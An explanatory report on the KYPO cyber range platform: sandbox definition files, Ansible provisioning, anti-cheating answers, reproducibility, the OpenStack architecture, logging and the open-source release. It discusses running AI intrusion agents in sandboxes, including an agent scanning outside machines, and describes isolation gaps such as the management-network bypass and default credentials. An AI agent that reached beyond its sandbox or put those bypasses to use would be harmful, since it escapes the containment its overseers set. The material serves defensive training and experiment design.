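The data's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its size. The organisers captured traffic only at the gateway between the team networks and the simulated internet. If an attacker broke into a public server and used it to reach an internal machine, the traffic data would include the break-in but not the move to the internal machine. A researcher would have to reconstruct that move from the logs, which identify machines by a different set of addresses. There are no logs from the firewalls, the gateway or the teams' Android tablets. Blue teams may also have interrupted the logging on their own machines, although the rules forbade it.

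It is also hard to tell from the data exactly what the attackers did. The timetable shows what they planned, but Tovarňák and colleagues noted that the real attacks could differ from it as the Blue teams responded. The published files don't include the scores or the Red team's own record of successful attacks. Anyone who wants to train or test a detection program has to work out which of the 9.5 million records belong to an attack.

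Tovarňák and colleagues overstated the data's realism when they described them as equal to data from real company networks. A handful of staff played the employees, and most of the activity fell within two working days. The data are also a poor baseline for how well or how quickly people break into networks, because the Red team knew the network in detail and had planted the weaknesses itself. The defenders' behaviour is more informative, because they had first seen the network only the day before, but there were just five teams.

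## How a sandbox is described in files

Masaryk University began developing a third generation of KYPO in 2018. In this version, the author of a training session describes the network and its machines in text files and stores them in a Git repository, a folder that includes the full history of changes to its files. Like earlier scenario files, these files cover the network's layout and the participants' roles, but they also cover the software on each machine.

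The usual alternative was to hand out each machine as a disk image, a single large file with the operating system and every program already installed. Vykopal and colleagues objected in 2021 that such images are hard to modify. To correct one setting, an instructor has to start the machine, make the change and distribute the whole image again. Other instructors can't tell what changed by looking at the file. SEED, a collection of more than 30 security labs, could serve hundreds of students, but its images were fixed and instructors found them difficult to adapt. With text files, an instructor can change one line, or reuse the description of a small company's network in several sessions.

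The files that describe a sandbox are together called a sandbox definition. According to KYPO's *Sandbox Definition*, the simplest one has a topology definition, `topology.yml`, which lists the machines and networks, and a playbook, `provisioning/playbook.yml`, which sets up the software. An optional third file, `variables.yml`, lets the correct answers differ between sandboxes. The learners' tasks go in a separate training definition.

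### The topology definition

Vykopal and colleagues illustrated the format with a network called `small-sandbox`, in which a server and a home computer sit behind separate routers. These lines describe the server and its connection (the notes after the `#` signs are not in the original file):

```yaml
hosts:
  - name: server
    base_box:                  # starting disk image
      image: debian-9-x86_64
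      man_user: debian         # administrator account
    flavor: tiny1x2            # size of the machine

networks:
  - name: server-switch
    cidr: 10.10.20.0/24        # address range

net_mappings:
  - host: server
    network: server-switch
    ip: 10.10.20.5
```

The format is YAML, which uses indentation to show which settings belong together. The complete file has these fields:

- `hosts` lists the end machines, `server` and `home`. Each has a base box (here Debian 9, a version of Linux), an account with administrator rights for configuring the machine, and a flavor, which is OpenStack's word for a virtual machine's size. In KYPO's *Topology Definition*, the `tiny1x2` size has one virtual processor, 2 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk.
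- `routers` lists `server-router` and `home-router`. They are virtual machines too, so they have the same settings, plus an address range for the side that faces the outside world.
- `networks` lists `server-switch` and `home-switch` with their address ranges. The `/24` means that the first 24 of an address's 32 bits are the same throughout the network, which leaves 256 addresses, from 10.10.20.0 to 10.10.20.255.
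- `net_mappings` connects hosts to networks, and `router_mappings` does the same for routers. The server has the address 10.10.20.5 and its router 10.10.20.1. On the other network, the home computer has 10.10.30.5 and its router 10.10.30.1.
- `groups` gives a name to a set of machines so that one provisioning instruction can apply to all of them. The example has one group, `user-accessible`, which contains `home` and `home-router`.

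When someone on the home computer opens a page on the server, the request passes through `home-switch`, `home-router`, `server-router` and then `server-switch`. Routers are the only way out of a local network, so an author can use the file alone to decide which machines an attacker has to pass through.

Later versions let the author hide a machine from the map that learners see, which is useful when finding the machine is part of the task. The author can also specify which networks learners may connect to directly. The developers renamed `man_user` to `mgmt_user`, and at the end of 2021 they deprecated the routers' separate outside ranges. Routers now reach one another and the internet through a shared network called `wan`.

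The author doesn't fully control the addresses. When OpenStack creates a network, it takes some of the lowest addresses for its own services, and which ones it takes can vary. If the author has given one of those addresses to a host, the build may fail, so a file that worked once could fail the next time. The hosts in the example avoid this problem because their addresses end in 5.

### Provisioning and base boxes

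The topology definition produces machines with little on them besides an operating system. Ansible, an open-source configuration tool, then installs and sets up everything else. It reads a playbook, which lists tasks and the machines they apply to. An example playbook in Vykopal and colleagues' conference slides has two tasks for `server`. The first installs the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the programming language PHP 5. The second copies a web application from the repository into the directory Apache serves pages from.

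For most tasks, the author specifies the desired result and Ansible works out the steps. Authors can package related tasks as a role and reuse it, for example to set up a vulnerable remote-login service in several trainings. The 2022 field manual for KYPO advises authors to write their own roles or download existing ones from Ansible Galaxy, a public library.

Ansible also needs an address and login account to reach each machine, so the platform generates an inventory of these for every sandbox, as KYPO's *Sandbox Provisioning* explains. The inventory includes ready-made groups, such as all routers or all hidden hosts, so an author can configure every router without listing each one. A playbook is required, but one that does nothing takes a single line.

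Base boxes are still disk images, but they contain only a minimal operating system, so many trainings can start from the same one. An author can take one from a third party or make one with Packer, an open-source tool that builds images from a configuration file and an operating system's installation disc. Making a good base box takes skills that many instructors lack, so Masaryk University published its own base boxes.

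Packer can produce images for different virtualisation software from the same source files, but the images aren't identical. Masaryk University's *Kali Linux Base image* describes two versions of Kali, a Linux system with security-testing tools. The OpenStack version gets a login account called `debian` when it starts. The version for VirtualBox, a program that runs virtual machines on an ordinary computer, has an account called `vagrant` with the password "vagrant", and it accepts remote logins. This does no harm on the learner's attacking machine. But if a target machine had the same account, an attacker could simply log in with that password, which wouldn't be possible in the OpenStack version.

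### The training definition

A training definition is a file in JSON, another text format that both people and programs can read. It divides a training into phases, which learners complete in a fixed order. Some phases only give information, and others are questionnaires, which can serve as tests before and after the training. In the main phases, learners must complete a task in the sandbox and submit a short text as proof.

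Vykopal and colleagues gave an example from a game called *Secret Laboratory*. The learner has to scan a server, find a vulnerable service and submit its name and version. The task is worth 100 points and should take five minutes. Three hints reveal which tool to use, which port (numbered network connection point) to scan and which option displays the version, and they deduct 10, 10 and 15 points respectively. The file also contains the expected answer and a worked solution with the exact command. It allows 100 wrong answers, so learners can realistically guess unless the instructor lowers the limit.

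The fixed order lets an author lead learners through the stages of an attack. It differs from the popular "jeopardy" type of security game, in which players choose among the available tasks. The drawback is that a learner who finds an unexpected route to the final target still has to submit the intermediate answers.

The platform records the answers learners submit, and it can also record the commands they type in the sandbox. One sample record contains the command `ssh alice@server` with the time, user, machine, working directory and sandbox number. An instructor can use these records to see where a class got stuck and to learn much more about how learners solved a task than the answers alone would show.

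### Different answers in each sandbox

If all sandboxes have the same answers, one student can pass them to the rest of the class. KYPO CRP can therefore generate some values separately for each sandbox. The author lists these values in `variables.yml`, and KYPO's *APG Variables* (APG stands for automatic problem generation) describes types for usernames, passwords, ports, IP addresses and sentences. In one example, the remote-login service Telnet runs on a random port between 1500 and 65000, excluding 2323, a common choice that students might guess. The playbook uses the generated number to set up the service, and the training definition uses the variable's name in place of a fixed answer.

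Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments*, tested personalized answers on homework in a security course with 207 students. Separate software on the students' own computers turned each student's identifier, such as an e-mail address, into a starting value for generating the answers, so the same identifier always produced the same values. Five of the eight tasks had personalized answers, and 160 students solved all eight.

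The researchers found seven suspicious cases, but only three involved someone else's answer. They dismissed one because the answer was "asd", which people often type as a test. In another, a student submitted a classmate's port number 90 seconds before the classmate did, and later explained that it was "a random number". A random choice from the permitted range would match that port about once in 63,500 attempts. In the third, a student submitted a classmate's answer before starting a personal sandbox, but both students said they had shared a laptop because of technical problems. The other four cases involved unusually fast solutions, or students who submitted answers at nearly the same time or from the same internet address.

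A correct personal answer doesn't prove that the student used the intended method. The instructors asked four randomly chosen students to demonstrate their work. One of them had printed a file on the server when the task was to capture its contents from network traffic.

Changing the answers can also make a task easier or harder. One password in the homework was a number from 1300 to 2000. A student who tried the numbers in order might succeed on the first attempt or only after about 700. This matters little when the tool tries the numbers quickly, but it could affect a comparison of solving times. The network stays the same in every version. SecGen, another open-source generator that Vykopal and colleagues discuss, can also vary the services and vulnerabilities. That makes copying even less useful, but makes it harder to keep the difficulty equal.

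### Cyber Sandbox Creator

Cyber Sandbox Creator uses the same topology and provisioning definitions to build a sandbox on a single laptop or desktop. According to Masaryk University's *Cyber Sandbox Creator*, it reads topology definitions with the same software package as KYPO CRP. The command `create-sandbox` turns the definition into files for Vagrant, a tool that creates and configures virtual machines. `manage-sandbox build` then creates the machines in VirtualBox and runs Ansible, and `manage-sandbox destroy` deletes the machines. Version 3.0.0, released in January 2022, added commands to suspend and resume a sandbox.

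The table gives the main differences as Vykopal and colleagues described them in 2021.

| Feature | KYPO CRP | Cyber Sandbox Creator |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on | OpenStack cloud | VirtualBox on one computer |
| Hosts in each sandbox | As many as the cloud has room for | About five |
| Parallel classes | As many as the cloud has room for | One |
| Learner's access | Browser, remote login or remote desktop | Directly on the computer |
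| Sandbox definition visible to learners | No | Yes |
| Tasks | In the same web portal | In separate software |

An instructor can run some trainings in the cloud or give them to students to build at home. One example is *Junior Hacker*, an introductory game in KYPO's public library, *Content*.

Whether students can see the sandbox definition matters most in an exam. A student who builds the sandbox locally has the playbook and can look in it for planted passwords and weaknesses without breaking into anything. The developers therefore used Cyber Sandbox Creator for practice and KYPO CRP for exams and competitions. Hiding the definition in the cloud helps only if the training isn't already public. This also applies to AI agents, which may have seen published solutions. Personal answers offer some protection on a laptop, although a skilled student could extract them from the generator, which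 Vykopal and colleagues thought would be harder than doing the homework.

### Experience from classes

About 380 students used the two environments in 31 sessions between 2019 and the 2021 paper. They included university students, professionals and high school students in a security competition. Classes with Cyber Sandbox Creator had between 10 and 200 students, while those with KYPO CRP usually had 10 to 30 because the cloud could hold a limited number of sandboxes. These figures are inconsistent if 380 is the total attendance, since one class of 200 and thirty classes of 10 would total 500. Most likely, some students attended several sessions and the developers counted them once.

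Most difficulties on laptops arose at the start. Students had different operating systems and hardware, and a few had trouble installing VirtualBox. Teachers had to write detailed instructions and be ready to help. Of the 45 students who answered the survey in the 2021 homework study, two mentioned that their computers lacked the resources to run the sandbox smoothly, and another two reported other technical problems. Students didn't have to install anything for the cloud version, but other people's computing tasks on the same cloud could make it unstable.

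Instructors reported that the approach saved them time, but Vykopal and colleagues didn't measure how much or compare the approach with preparing the same class from disk images. The evidence that other people could use the files is stronger. Instructors at institutions in several European countries ran sessions, and when they used Cyber Sandbox Creator, they did so without the developers' help in class. Students on a course also wrote their own definitions and ran the games for their classmates.

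### What a Git revision fixes and what can still change

Vykopal and colleagues wrote in 2021 that instructors could create the same environment repeatedly, for different classes or for individual students. This works well over a short period. *A Practical Evaluation of KYPO Cyber Range Capacity and Resource Constraints* (Bokri, 2025) describes an exercise at the Belgian laboratory Cylab with 30 sandboxes built from one definition. But sandboxes built a year apart, or on different clouds, are more likely to differ.

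Git identifies every saved state of a repository, called a commit, by a value calculated from its contents, so changing a single character in a playbook gives the new commit a different identifier. An instructor who adds a definition to KYPO CRP has to enter a revision, but it doesn't need to be a commit. The instructions in KYPO's *Sandbox Definition* describe the revision as "mostly master", the traditional name for a repository's main branch, which is updated with every change. Two groups of sandboxes created from `master` a month apart can therefore come from different files. The instructions for KYPO's demonstration training are better because they tell the user to enter the identifier of the latest commit.

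A fixed commit preserves the machine names, addresses and connections, the playbook, and any files stored alongside it, but it records base boxes and machine sizes only by name. In December 2020, Masaryk University archived an example topology, *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Topology Definition*, with checksums, short codes that reveal any later change to a file. The example contains a 1.1 kB description and a diagram but no disk images.

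**Base boxes.** Each OpenStack cloud has its own collection of images. Bokri's topology definition names an image called `debian-11-man` and machine sizes called `super-tiny` and `mini-flavor`, so another institution would have to create these or edit the file. A missing image causes an obvious failure, and a 2024 release of KYPO added a check for invalid images. Different images with the same name on two clouds are a worse problem, because both builds may succeed and the difference may go unnoticed. To prevent this, the operator can put a version in the image's name, never replace an image under an existing name, publish its checksum and keep a copy. Keeping only the Packer files isn't enough. For example, the instructions for Masaryk University's *Windows 10 Base image* have anyone who builds the OpenStack version locally download drivers from an address labelled "stable", where the file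 may change.

The playbook from the 2021 slides has Ansible refresh its list of available packages and install Apache, MySQL and PHP 5 if they are missing. It doesn't specify versions, so a later build may install newer ones. Debian 9, the system in the topology example, packaged PHP 7 but not PHP 5, so the playbook would fail there without an additional package source.

A version change can also make the scoring wrong. In *Secret Laboratory*, the expected answer contains the version of the vulnerable service. If a new build installed an updated version, a learner who scanned the server correctly would have their answer marked wrong, and the update might have removed the vulnerability. Authors can prevent both problems by specifying exact versions and keeping their own copies of the packages, since public repositories often remove old ones. They should also pin the version of every role from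 Ansible Galaxy or copy the role into the Git repository.

Attack exercises often need outdated software, but old packages become harder to find after a system reaches the end of its support, so somebody has to preserve them. By December 2026, seven of the eleven systems with an end-of-support date on KYPO's image list had passed it, including Debian 10, Debian 11 and Windows 10.

A sandbox's machines can reach the internet through their routers, so a task that depends on an outside website or update server can change or stop working even if the sandbox stays the same. To prevent this, the author can put a copy of the service inside the sandbox and block outside connections after the build finishes.

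Timing can vary between sandboxes because machines may start in a different order and a busy physical server can slow them down. An attack that depends on a short delay might then work in one sandbox and fail in another. Operators can reserve processor capacity and run checks before letting anyone in, such as confirming that every service responds. Some variation will remain, which is another reason to run repeated trials.

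An experimenter needs to note the version of KYPO CRP because the platform has also changed. A 2022 release introduced new sandbox identifiers and came with advice to delete all existing sandboxes, and in 2024 the developers replaced Terraform, the tool that requests machines from the cloud, with OpenTofu. The training definition needs its own record because instructors upload it separately and can edit it in the portal. The 2021 paper's sample record of a wrong answer contains numbers for the sandbox, its pool and the training definition, but no Git commit. Where the answers vary, the experimenter also has to save the generated values, because a new sandbox may get different ones.

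The most reliable way to reproduce the disks' contents is to build the sandbox once, save the machines as images and start every trial from those. This brings back the large files that the third generation was meant to replace, but the text files can still be used to inspect or change the design. Without saved images, an operator can measure the drift by building the same commit twice, a month apart, and comparing the installed package versions and file checksums. Vykopal and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

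## How the platform builds a sandbox on OpenStack

KYPO CRP leaves the creation of virtual machines to OpenStack. It turns the topology definition into requests to the cloud, waits for the machines to start and then logs in to configure them. OpenStack consists of separate services, and every sandbox depends on four of them:

- Nova, the computing service, starts the virtual machines and gives each one the processors and memory of its flavor. It also supplies a console, which shows a machine's screen and accepts keystrokes even if the machine's network is broken.
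- Neutron creates the networks between the machines. It also applies firewall rules, which OpenStack collects into "security groups".
- Glance stores the base boxes, and each machine's disk starts as a copy of one.
- Keystone checks who is making a request. KYPO CRP identifies itself with an application credential, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password.

According to KYPO's *OpenStack Requirements*, Neutron has to let users define their own internal networks. Provider networks, which a cloud's administrator ties to existing physical ones, don't work. Each installation also needs two floating IPs, addresses through which outsiders can reach a machine in the cloud, with no firewall restricting them. Only the administrator can set up some of this, so a researcher with an ordinary account on a university cloud may have to ask for help before starting.

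### The platform's own parts

Operators install the platform in two steps. First, according to KYPO's *Overview*, Terraform creates the security groups, the basic images, two servers, and a base network that links the servers to all the sandboxes. One server is a proxy that handles only SSH logins to sandboxes. The other runs Kubernetes, which starts containers and restarts them if they fail. In the second step, Helm installs KYPO CRP's own services on the Kubernetes server.

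These services are microservices, small programs that each do one job. The sandbox service builds and deletes sandboxes, the training service runs the sessions, and another service manages users and their roles. A separate store holds the answers that differ between sandboxes, and the training service looks them up when a trainee submits an answer. KYPO's *Platform Components* also describes a service that picks a trainee's next task based on how the trainee did on earlier ones. The web portal runs in the user's browser and calls the other services.

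The platform used to be harder to install. At the 2020 release, operators had to combine shell scripts, Ansible and Heat, which is OpenStack's tool for creating resources from templates. The developers soon switched to Terraform for their own installations but had to maintain a separate version for everyone else. They later moved both to the same Terraform code. In *How we migrated from Ansible Docker Compose to Helm Kubernetes*, tom_sapak (2022), a KYPO developer who helped build the new method, counted ten microservices and up to eight supporting services, and considered the method more reliable.

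Every sandbox also contains a management access node (MAN), a machine that its author didn't list. It is the only machine in the sandbox connected to the base network, and a separate management network links it to all the others. The platform configures the machines through the MAN, and users' SSH connections also pass through it. The MAN adds considerable overhead in small sandboxes. In the training that Bokri ran in 2025, it took 2 of each sandbox's 4 GB of memory and 17 of its 41 GB of disk space.

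KYPO's *Topology Instance* describes two more special machines, one for user access and one that connects the routers. The page dates from when the platform built sandboxes with Heat. Bokri lists only the MAN, so the developers have probably moved the other two machines' work to it.

### From Git to a running sandbox

An instructor first enters the address of the definition's Git repository and a revision in the portal, then creates a pool with a maximum number of sandboxes. The platform ties the pool to the current commit of that revision, as KYPO's *Pool* explains. So all the pool's sandboxes come from the same files, even if the definition follows `master` and someone later updates that branch.

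An instructor who wants to use the updated files has to make a new pool. This can be a nuisance while somebody is still writing a playbook, and in November 2024 the user Miroslaw Malinowski posted a proposal on KYPO's public issue list for a way to refresh an existing pool. The restriction is useful for repeated trials, though, because nobody can accidentally change the files partway through a series.

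The instructor then chooses how many sandboxes to allocate. The platform downloads and reads the definition, and each sandbox goes through three stages:

1. **Allocation.** Terraform asks OpenStack to create the networks and machines. Its replacement since June 2024, OpenTofu, is an open-source offshoot that the developers chose because of Terraform's licence, according to KYPO's *Version 24.06* (2024).
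2. **Networking.** Ansible sets up the machines' network connections and distributes the users' login keys. The platform supplies the instructions, so the author writes nothing for this stage.
3. **Provisioning.** Ansible runs the author's playbook. It logs in to Linux machines through SSH and to Windows machines through WinRM, Microsoft's system for remote management.

The networking stage can also limit packet size. KYPO's Ansible role for network interfaces has a default maximum of 1,442 bytes, 58 fewer than the usual Ethernet limit. This probably leaves room for extra addressing like the kind VXLAN adds to each packet, which caused the size problem that Tovarňák described in 2017.

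The portal shows whether each stage is queued, running, finished or failed. Once the sandboxes are ready, the instructor creates a training instance, which combines a training definition with an unlocked pool, and gives the trainees its access token. When a trainee logs in to the portal and enters the token, the platform assigns them a sandbox and locks it to show that it is in use.

The training part is optional. According to KYPO's *Training Workflow*, an instructor can connect to the machines directly and do anything with them. An experimenter who only needs a network to attack can therefore skip the tasks, hints and tokens.

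### Failed builds and fresh sandboxes

If a stage fails, the instructor can open its details, read the error message and restart that stage without repeating the earlier ones. According to KYPO's *Pool* page, only the networking and provisioning stages can be restarted, but KYPO's *Version 22.12* (2022) lists restarting the allocation stage as a new feature. The restriction on the *Pool* page is probably left over from an older version, although the page also covers e-mail notifications, which were added in June 2024. If a restart doesn't work, the instructor can delete the sandbox and allocate another.

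Deleting is also safer than restarting in an experiment. A playbook that stopped halfway has already changed the machines. When it runs again, most Ansible tasks don't change settings that are already correct, but plain shell commands are repeated. The restarted sandbox may then differ slightly from one built successfully on the first attempt.

The delete button creates a cleanup request for the sandbox. The portal doesn't normally delete a locked sandbox, which protects a trainee from losing work to an accidental click, but an instructor can force the deletion of all the sandboxes in a pool. Other buttons delete only the failed sandboxes or only the unlocked ones. After a cleanup, the instructor can allocate a replacement in the same pool, and the platform builds it from the same commit.

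The portal has no action for returning a sandbox to a saved state, so every reset requires a full build, including any software downloads in the playbook. An operator who prefers to start from saved disk images has to manage them with OpenStack's own tools.

### How users get in

Most trainees work in the browser, where they right-click a machine on the network map and open either a text console or a full desktop. Apache Guacamole, a program that displays remote computers on a web page, provides both. A text console needs a Linux machine that accepts passwords. A desktop needs a remote desktop service on the machine and a special property on its image, so the author and the operator have to make it available. The developers now advise against an older console that works through OpenStack and needs no such preparation, because it can be slow and doesn't support copy and paste.

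The alternative is SSH from the user's own computer. According to KYPO's *Sandbox Access*, the portal provides a ZIP file with a key and a configuration file, and the connection passes through the proxy and the MAN before it reaches the chosen machine. Instructors and trainees get different keys:

- An instructor's key belongs to the whole pool. It opens every machine in a sandbox over the management network, including the MAN.
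- A trainee's key belongs to one sandbox. It works only through networks that the author has opened to users, and the author also has to add a ready-made Ansible role to the machines concerned. Trainees pass through the proxy and the MAN but can't log in to them.

SSH is more convenient than browser access for automated attackers because a program can use it without imitating clicks. An experimenter could give an AI intrusion agent the trainee's key and let it start from a single machine. The instructor's key would let the agent log in to every target.

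### What keeps sandboxes apart

Sandboxes built from the same definition have identical internal addresses, but the addresses don't clash because each sandbox has its own virtual networks. *Automation of Cyber Range Federation Using KYPO CRP* (Snellings, 2023) describes two copies of the network 192.168.20.0/24 side by side on one installation.

According to the official documentation, every sandbox has its own MAN, and Bokri counted one for each of 30 sandboxes when calculating the disk space they needed. Snellings's thesis instead shows a single MAN serving all the sandboxes in a pool, which would connect trainees who are supposed to be separate. Snellings worked out the layout from configuration files and running machines, so the most likely explanation is a misreading.

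Even with separate MANs, the sandboxes aren't fully isolated, because all the MANs share the base network with the proxy and the server that runs the platform. An intruder who took over one MAN could try to attack the other MANs, the proxy or the server. Security groups control which connections are allowed, and anyone with sufficient rights in the OpenStack project can change them. An operator who plans to let in skilled attackers should read the security group rules and test them from inside a MAN.

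The management network can also let an attacker bypass part of a scenario. It reaches every machine in the sandbox but doesn't appear in the topology definition. Suppose the scenario's author intends an attacker to pass through two routers to reach a database. An attacker who controls the first machine will find an extra network connection there, and can use it to skip both routers if the firewall rules let ordinary machines connect to one another over it. The author can block the management network in the playbook, according to KYPO's answers to common questions, but then the organiser can no longer log in to help. A less drastic rule would accept management connections only from the MAN.

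Sandboxes can connect to the internet by default, at least in the installation Snellings examined. Traffic from a sandbox goes through the sandbox's router, then the MAN and then an OpenStack router, which replaces the sender's address with its own. The OpenStack router keeps track of each connection so that replies reach the sender, but an outsider can't start a connection to a machine in the sandbox. Snellings used this route to install software from Debian's public archive on a sandbox router. KYPO's installation instructions also require an OpenStack router with internet access.

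OpenStack's virtual networks don't prevent a trainee who mistypes an address, or an AI agent that looks for targets outside the sandbox, from scanning a stranger's computer. The claim in KYPO's general description of sandboxes that everything runs "without affecting the external infrastructure" is therefore too strong.

An author can block outgoing traffic on the sandbox's own machines, but an intruder who gains administrator rights on them can remove the block. Rules in the security groups or on a firewall outside the sandbox are more robust. Cutting the OpenStack router off from the internet altogether is usually impractical, since the portal and the proxy need their floating IPs. If the playbook downloads packages, the author also has to wait until the build finishes before applying the restrictions.

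### What the platform records

According to KYPO's *Logs*, KYPO CRP records training events such as starting a level, taking a hint, displaying the solution and giving up. It saves both right and wrong answers and counts the wrong ones. Each event also includes the time since the trainee started and the sandbox, pool and training numbers, so an instructor can work out how long each task took.

The platform logs commands only if the author adds a logging role to the playbook. According to KYPO's *How to Use It*, logging works only on Debian-based images, which include Ubuntu and Kali. The log covers commands typed in Bash, the usual Linux command line, and in Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. The machine sends each command to the MAN, which forwards it to a central server. Software there sorts the records and stores them in Elasticsearch, a searchable database.

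The command log shows what a student tried, but it leaves large gaps in the record of a break-in. It contains commands without their output, so an instructor can see that somebody scanned a server but not what the scan found. It doesn't cover Windows machines. Running a Python script appears as one line, however many things the script does. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in a web application may never open a Bash session that the platform can log. The records also leave out network traffic, which the first generation of KYPO routinely captured.

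Instructors can follow progress on a timeline during the session. The December 2022 release added a timeline of each trainee's commands and an automatic check that logging works. Without the check, an instructor might discover a missing log only after the class, when the sandboxes are gone. After the session, the instructor can compare how trainees went through the tasks, or download all the events and commands as JSON files for analysis elsewhere.

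### Control by program

Since the portal works by calling the microservices, other programs can call them too. Their interfaces follow REST, a common style in which a program sends ordinary web requests, and a login service protects them. The main functions available are:

- registering sandbox definitions, and creating and deleting sandboxes (sandbox service)
- creating and managing trainings (training service)
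- managing users, groups and roles (user and group service)
- retrieving events and commands for one or more trainings (Elasticsearch service)

This covers most of what an experimenter needs for a series of trials. A script could allocate a sandbox, wait for all three stages to finish, start the agent, collect the logs, delete the sandbox and begin again. The experimenter would have to write the code that starts the agent, and also the code that decides whether it succeeded, unless the agent submits answers as a trainee would.

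An operator can also use vydrazde's *Terraform KYPO Provider*, an add-on for describing KYPO's own resources in text files, just as Terraform users describe cloud machines. Its example registers the *Junior Hacker* game from the revision `master`, but an experimenter should enter a commit instead.

Scripts may need repairs when the platform changes. In December 2022, new sandbox identifiers affected many of the interfaces, and any program that called them with the old numbers would have stopped working. An experimenter can avoid this by using one version for the whole series of experiments.

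### Hardware and the dependence on OpenStack

An institution that already has an OpenStack cloud needs only spare capacity on it. For everyone else, the project has published these requirements:

| Purpose | Processors | Memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, according to the project's website | 2 cores | 16 GB | 40 GB |
| KYPO Lite, a version for one computer | 8 virtual processors (minimum 4) | 48 GB | 250 GB |
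| Production: a virtual machine | 2 cores | 16 GB | 100 GB |
| Production: a physical server, needed as well | 16 cores | 128 GB | 2 TB |

The production figures come from Masaryk University, which also specifies at least two network interfaces for the server. The website's figures for testing look too low. The instructions for KYPO Lite, which puts OpenStack and the whole platform inside a single virtual machine, specify three times as much memory. Snellings reported a minimum of 32 GB in 2023 and used a computer with 48 GB. The smaller of the two types of rented Google machine recommended in the KYPO Lite instructions has 32 GB, so that amount is probably enough for a small sandbox.

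KYPO Lite is meant for trying out the platform and writing trainings. Its sandboxes are virtual machines inside another virtual machine, sometimes with a third layer around them. This nesting makes them slow, so KYPO's instructions advise against using KYPO Lite for production. It would also be a poor choice for timing attacks.

OpenStack lets the platform scale. Masaryk University describes starting with one server and expanding to tens or hundreds, and the sandbox definitions can stay the same. The tools around it, such as Ansible, are widely used, so administrators can apply what they learn for KYPO CRP elsewhere. Institutions also don't have to own the servers. In 2021 the developers added a choice between two types of console, which CONCORDIA credited with making the platform compatible with commercial OpenStack providers.

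The disadvantage of this design is that an institution starting from nothing has to install and maintain OpenStack, Kubernetes and the KYPO services before anyone can start an exercise. Vykopal and colleagues listed difficult deployment and heavy resource requirements among the drawbacks of cyber ranges in general, and the university has likewise acknowledged that OpenStack might deter some companies.

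KYPO CRP supports only OpenStack, so a company cannot switch to a different cloud, although the first generation had a driver that was meant to let operators replace the cloud. The developers tested KYPO CRP on OpenStack releases from Train (2019) to Yoga (2022). A new release comes out about every six months, so by December 2026 an operator had to choose between an old release that the developers had tested and a current one that might work.

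Renting from a commercial provider removes much of the maintenance but gives the provider control over the outer network, so an operator has to find out which firewall rules a customer can change.

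## Open-source release, European projects and the move to CyberRangeCZ, 2019 to 2026

In September 2019, foreign experts were still travelling to Brno to train on KYPO. By November 2020, anyone with an OpenStack cloud could download the software and run it there. Masaryk University dates the decision to release it to 2019–2020. The release came through CONCORDIA, one of four pilot projects that the EU funded to prepare a European network of cybersecurity expertise. The university was one of CONCORDIA's more than 50 partners.

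### What the university released

On 12 November 2020, CONCORDIA announced that the platform's code was available on GitLab, a Git hosting service, with documentation on a separate website. The university also released Cyber Sandbox Creator, a tool for building sandboxes on a single computer, and Vykopal and colleagues mention example trainings for both. Newcomers could therefore build a range and try it out, but they had to supply the servers and staff. Jakub Čegan, who managed the platform, acknowledged in CONCORDIA's *Do you need a cyber range?* that an organisation needed someone to deploy the whole platform or had to ask the university's team for help.

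The permissive MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the KYPO CRP code, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. A company could build a commercial training product on the platform and keep its improvements secret. The code comes with no warranty. The licence covers only the platform's own code, so an instructor who puts Windows in a sandbox still needs a licence from Microsoft. The MIT licence has no end date, so organisations can keep using and changing the code now that the university has stopped developing it.

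### Why it was free

The main reason for the open-source release was the shortage of security experts. Čegan argued that many universities and organisations couldn't afford to develop or buy a range, and that a free one would let them put their effort into teaching. Tesař (2021) reported in *Tým z MU přetváří svět kyberbezpečnosti* that commercial suppliers usually charged millions of crowns for comparable software. Čegan also told Tesař that public money had paid for KYPO, so everyone should benefit, in the Czech Republic and abroad.

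CONCORDIA also had a political aim, to make Europe less dependent on others for its digital security, and presented the release as a step towards "digital sovereignty".

CONCORDIA preferred to have institutions share scenarios in an open format and build them on their own ranges, rather than connect several ranges over a network for a single exercise. It considered content the most important part of a range and noted that developing it takes a lot of time. KYPO's text-based sandbox definitions suited this approach.

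These arguments are sensible, but in 2020 they were still hopes because the public software was new. A free licence also removes only the licence fee, not the work of installing the platform. CONCORDIA acknowledged in a later update that installing it together with OpenStack could be demanding, and Masaryk University responded with KYPO Lite, the single-machine version.

Čegan welcomed contributions from anyone but told Tesař that the university team wanted to keep the project in-house because it had plenty of ideas for further development. The team also offered consulting, training and other services for the free software.

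### The Innovation Radar prize

The release won KYPO CRP the European Commission's Innovation Radar Prize within a year. The Innovation Radar looks for promising results from EU-funded research, and its annual prize brings them to the attention of investors and the media. More than 2,000 innovators could apply in 2021. Twelve finalists prepared with consultants and presented online to an expert jury, according to CONCORDIA's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform is the European Commission’s Innovation Radar Prize Winner*. They had to explain what problem their innovation solved and how they planned to develop it.

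On 21 October 2021, KYPO won the Innovation Radar Prize in the category for disruptive technologies, those that could significantly change their field. According to the certificate, European Commission's *Innovation Radar Prize 2021* (2021), it won as an open-source training platform that addresses Europe's cybersecurity skills gap. Čegan thought the jury had liked the free software and the ability to share content.

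The prize is good evidence that the jury found the idea and plans convincing. It is much weaker evidence of how well the software works, because a presentation can't show how often sandboxes fail to build or how much users learn.

### Training first, defence exercises later

Masaryk University's profile of the platform on CONCORDIA's website is more cautious than the publicity. It describes educating students and training professionals as proven uses, based on university classes and courses for energy companies. Support for cyber defence exercises could come in the future, "if users will provide enough interest in the topic". The profile also lists "Cyber Defense Exercises" as a service, but this probably refers to events that the university's staff could organise, not to functions of the downloadable software.

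It is doubtful that the public software ran Cyber Czech. The early exercises used an older generation of KYPO on a different cloud, and the last confirmed run took place twenty months before the release. The third generation was already in development by then, so the organisers may have used early parts of it. But the release announcements refer to Cyber Czech only as experience that the platform builds on, which does not show that any of the old code was reused.

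KYPO CRP's training functions score answers to a series of tasks, which covers little of what Cyber Czech's organisers had to score. The organisers also needed a simulated internet for the Red team's attacks. Someone who installs KYPO CRP can build the machines for such an exercise from a sandbox definition, but shouldn't expect it to provide the full scoring or the simulated internet.

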